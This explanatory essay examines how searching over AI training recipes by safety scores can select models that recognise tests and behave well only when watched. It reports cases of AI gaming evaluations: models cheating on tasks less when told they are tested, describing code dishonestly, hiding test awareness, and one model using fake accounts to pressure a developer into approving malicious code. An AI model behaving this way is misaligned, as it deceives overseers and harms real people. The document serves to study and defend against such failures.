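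For example, suppose 10% of the lower-scoring half of answers are misaligned and 30% of the higher-scoring half. A random answer then has a 20% chance of being misaligned, and the highest-scoring of four random answers has a 29% chance. The same reasoning applies to picking the highest-scoring of several random recipes, but not directly to Bayesian optimization, where each choice depends on earlier scores.

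Africa and Mani deliberately introduced flaws into open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, then tested seven training methods on them. For most combinations of method and flaw, η varied by less than 10 percentage points, so selection should have had little effect. Reward hacking fell in most runs, but training on a single unselected answer reduced it about as much as picking from up to 16 answers. The drop seems to have come mainly from training on the model's own answers.

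Sycophancy, by contrast, fell in only 25% of 174 runs. Training on one unselected answer per prompt lowered it by 0.7 points on average, while training on the answer in which the model was most confident raised it by 4.2 points. Picking answers with a separate reward model also raised it. The increase occurred mostly in base models and was almost absent in models that had already been instruction-tuned. Harmful compliance, which the methods did not select for, increased in 489 of 494 runs.

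These experiments select answers, so they do not show how often selecting training recipes would go wrong. They do suggest a check that needs no extra training. The developer can audit some of the rejected models as well as the selected one, and see whether misbehaviour in the audit rises with the score that guided the search. Auditing a few dozen models would give only a rough estimate, but it should reveal a strong relationship if there is one.

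### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness can produce the same kind of hidden failure as a cue from the training data. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests new models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An earlier AISI study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned possible testing in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned before answering, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 in 17.1%. The tests differed, so these figures do not measure a trend.

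A model can consider whether it is being tested without changing what it does. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where its behaviour did change. It found evidence connecting awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. However, cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little indication of whether these choices made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

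*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Claude models were given a task they could complete by cheating, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but the older Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 therefore cheated 46 points less than Fable 5.1 with the line and 23 points less without it, so about half of the apparent improvement depended on the model being told it was in a test. The experiment took only a couple of days and used an unusually obvious cue, so peralice calls the findings very tentative.

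Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). In simulated repeats, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model believes it is in a simulation.

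Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of the test. A developer who compares training recipes by their safety scores faces the same uncertainty.

### How selection could favour awareness

Let a be the share of test prompts that a model recognises as tests. The harmful-answer rate that the developer measures is then

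a · (rate when it recognises a test) + (1 − a) · (rate when it does not)

Suppose one candidate behaves the same in tests and in use, and gives harmful answers to 6% of harmful requests. Another recognises half of the test prompts as tests and answers those safely, but gives harmful answers to 8% of the rest, so its measured rate is 4%. Under a 5% limit, the search rejects the first model and accepts the second, which is more harmful in use. A larger test of the same kind would only measure the 4% more precisely.

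Selection can favour awareness in this way only if recipes differ in how often their models recognise tests or in how strongly recognition affects behaviour. Even if they don't, the developer still underestimates how harmful the models are. In the extreme case, a model that recognised 96% of tests and behaved well whenever it did would have a measured rate of misbehaviour of at most 4%, however badly it behaved otherwise. The finding about Mythos 5.2 shows that awareness can be common enough for this problem to matter, though not that Mythos 5.2 behaves like this.

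A model might also behave well in tests because its goal is to score well. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* uses the term "fitness-seeking" for motives centred on doing well in training and evaluation. One such model might aim for reward on the current task, and another might aim to be chosen for deployment. Either would try to do well where it expected to be checked and might work carelessly elsewhere. A search that maximises helpfulness scores under safety limits could favour such models, because they aim to score well on both helpfulness and safety.

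The essay describes its analysis as speculative and gives reasons why developers might notice the problem. A model that cares only about its current reward has little reason to hide its behaviour for long, so it may cheat openly, and may even admit to misbehaviour if the developer rewards admissions. A model that wants to be deployed has more reason to hide what it does, and would be harder to detect with the tests that decide deployment.

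Even blatant cheating is hard to detect. In the Fable 5.2 tests, the automated grader flagged solutions as cheating, but peralice at first thought the flags were mistaken because the model's descriptions of its solutions looked honest. The code actually used different numbers from the ones the model had described.

Redwood Research suggests inoculation prompting as one way to make fitness-seeking less likely. Given what Dubiński and colleagues found, a developer who uses it should also test the model with instructions that resemble the inoculation prompt.

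### Limits on awareness

A developer can add a safety limit on how often a model mentions being tested, as Anthropic's automated researchers did in their larger searches. This rejects recipes that make such mentions more common, but it can miss models that recognise a test without mentioning it. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) examines a model that acts differently under oversight. On an outside benchmark, this model mentioned being tested in 0–1% of episodes, compared with 6–23% for the original model and a control. A search with a 5% limit would have accepted it and rejected the other two.

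Measurements of a model's internal activity can reveal some awareness of being tested that the model does not state. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models. For every model, the best classifier gave a randomly chosen test prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen deployment prompt more than 70% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. This shows that internal activity differs between the two kinds of prompt, but the classifiers are too weak to judge a single conversation reliably, and the result does not show that the difference affects behaviour. Outside auditors often lack the access needed for such measurements, and Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that developers should provide it.

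A limit on awareness also penalises a model for correctly recognising a test. As cheema notes, under Anthropic's guidance Claude may point out a suspected test but should behave the same whether or not it is being tested. Comparing a model's behaviour with and without a cue that announces a test would measure safety more directly. In peralice's experiment, the difference was 27 points for Fable 5.2 and 4 points for Fable 5.1. The comparison still misses part of the effect if the model also recognises the test without the cue.

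### What more realistic audits can find

New scenarios can expose a recipe that works only on familiar prompts, and realistic scenarios make a test harder to recognise. The final check on the automated researchers' recipes used an auditing tool called Petri. Souly and colleagues improved Petri by copying the tools and message patterns of a real coding assistant. When they used it to simulate ordinary work, the best of the models tested could tell the simulations from real use only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

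The models still judged scenarios to be more test-like than real use when those scenarios offered a chance to sabotage safety research. Some of this may be unavoidable, because if a model rarely encounters such a task in real use, the task itself is evidence of a test, however realistic the details are.

The audit can also introduce its own selection effect. In Petri, the model running the audit can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try again when the tested model mentions a test. In the final conversation, the tested model may not have recognized the test, or the auditor may have missed signs that it did. Souly and colleagues expect such misses to have only a minor effect with current models. A developer who runs thousands of audits during a search should still count test awareness across all attempts, not just the final one.

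Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested. They caution that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident of not being caught, or only after some other trigger. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) formalises this limitation, arguing that a finite set of behavioural tests cannot distinguish an aligned model from one that behaves the same way in those tests and differently elsewhere. The argument applies whether the second model is pursuing a hidden aim or has merely learned to associate certain formats with certain behaviour.

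Passing an audit can still be useful evidence, but how useful depends on how often misaligned models pass. In the first example, 10% of them did, and a pass raised the chance that a model was aligned from 10% to 50%. If awareness let 60% of misaligned models pass, a pass would raise that chance only to 14%.

A developer can estimate this pass rate by training some models to have known flaws, for example on mixtures like those of Dubiński and colleagues, and running the whole suite on them. If six of ten flawed models passed, the true pass rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The estimate would apply only to flaws like those the developer planted.
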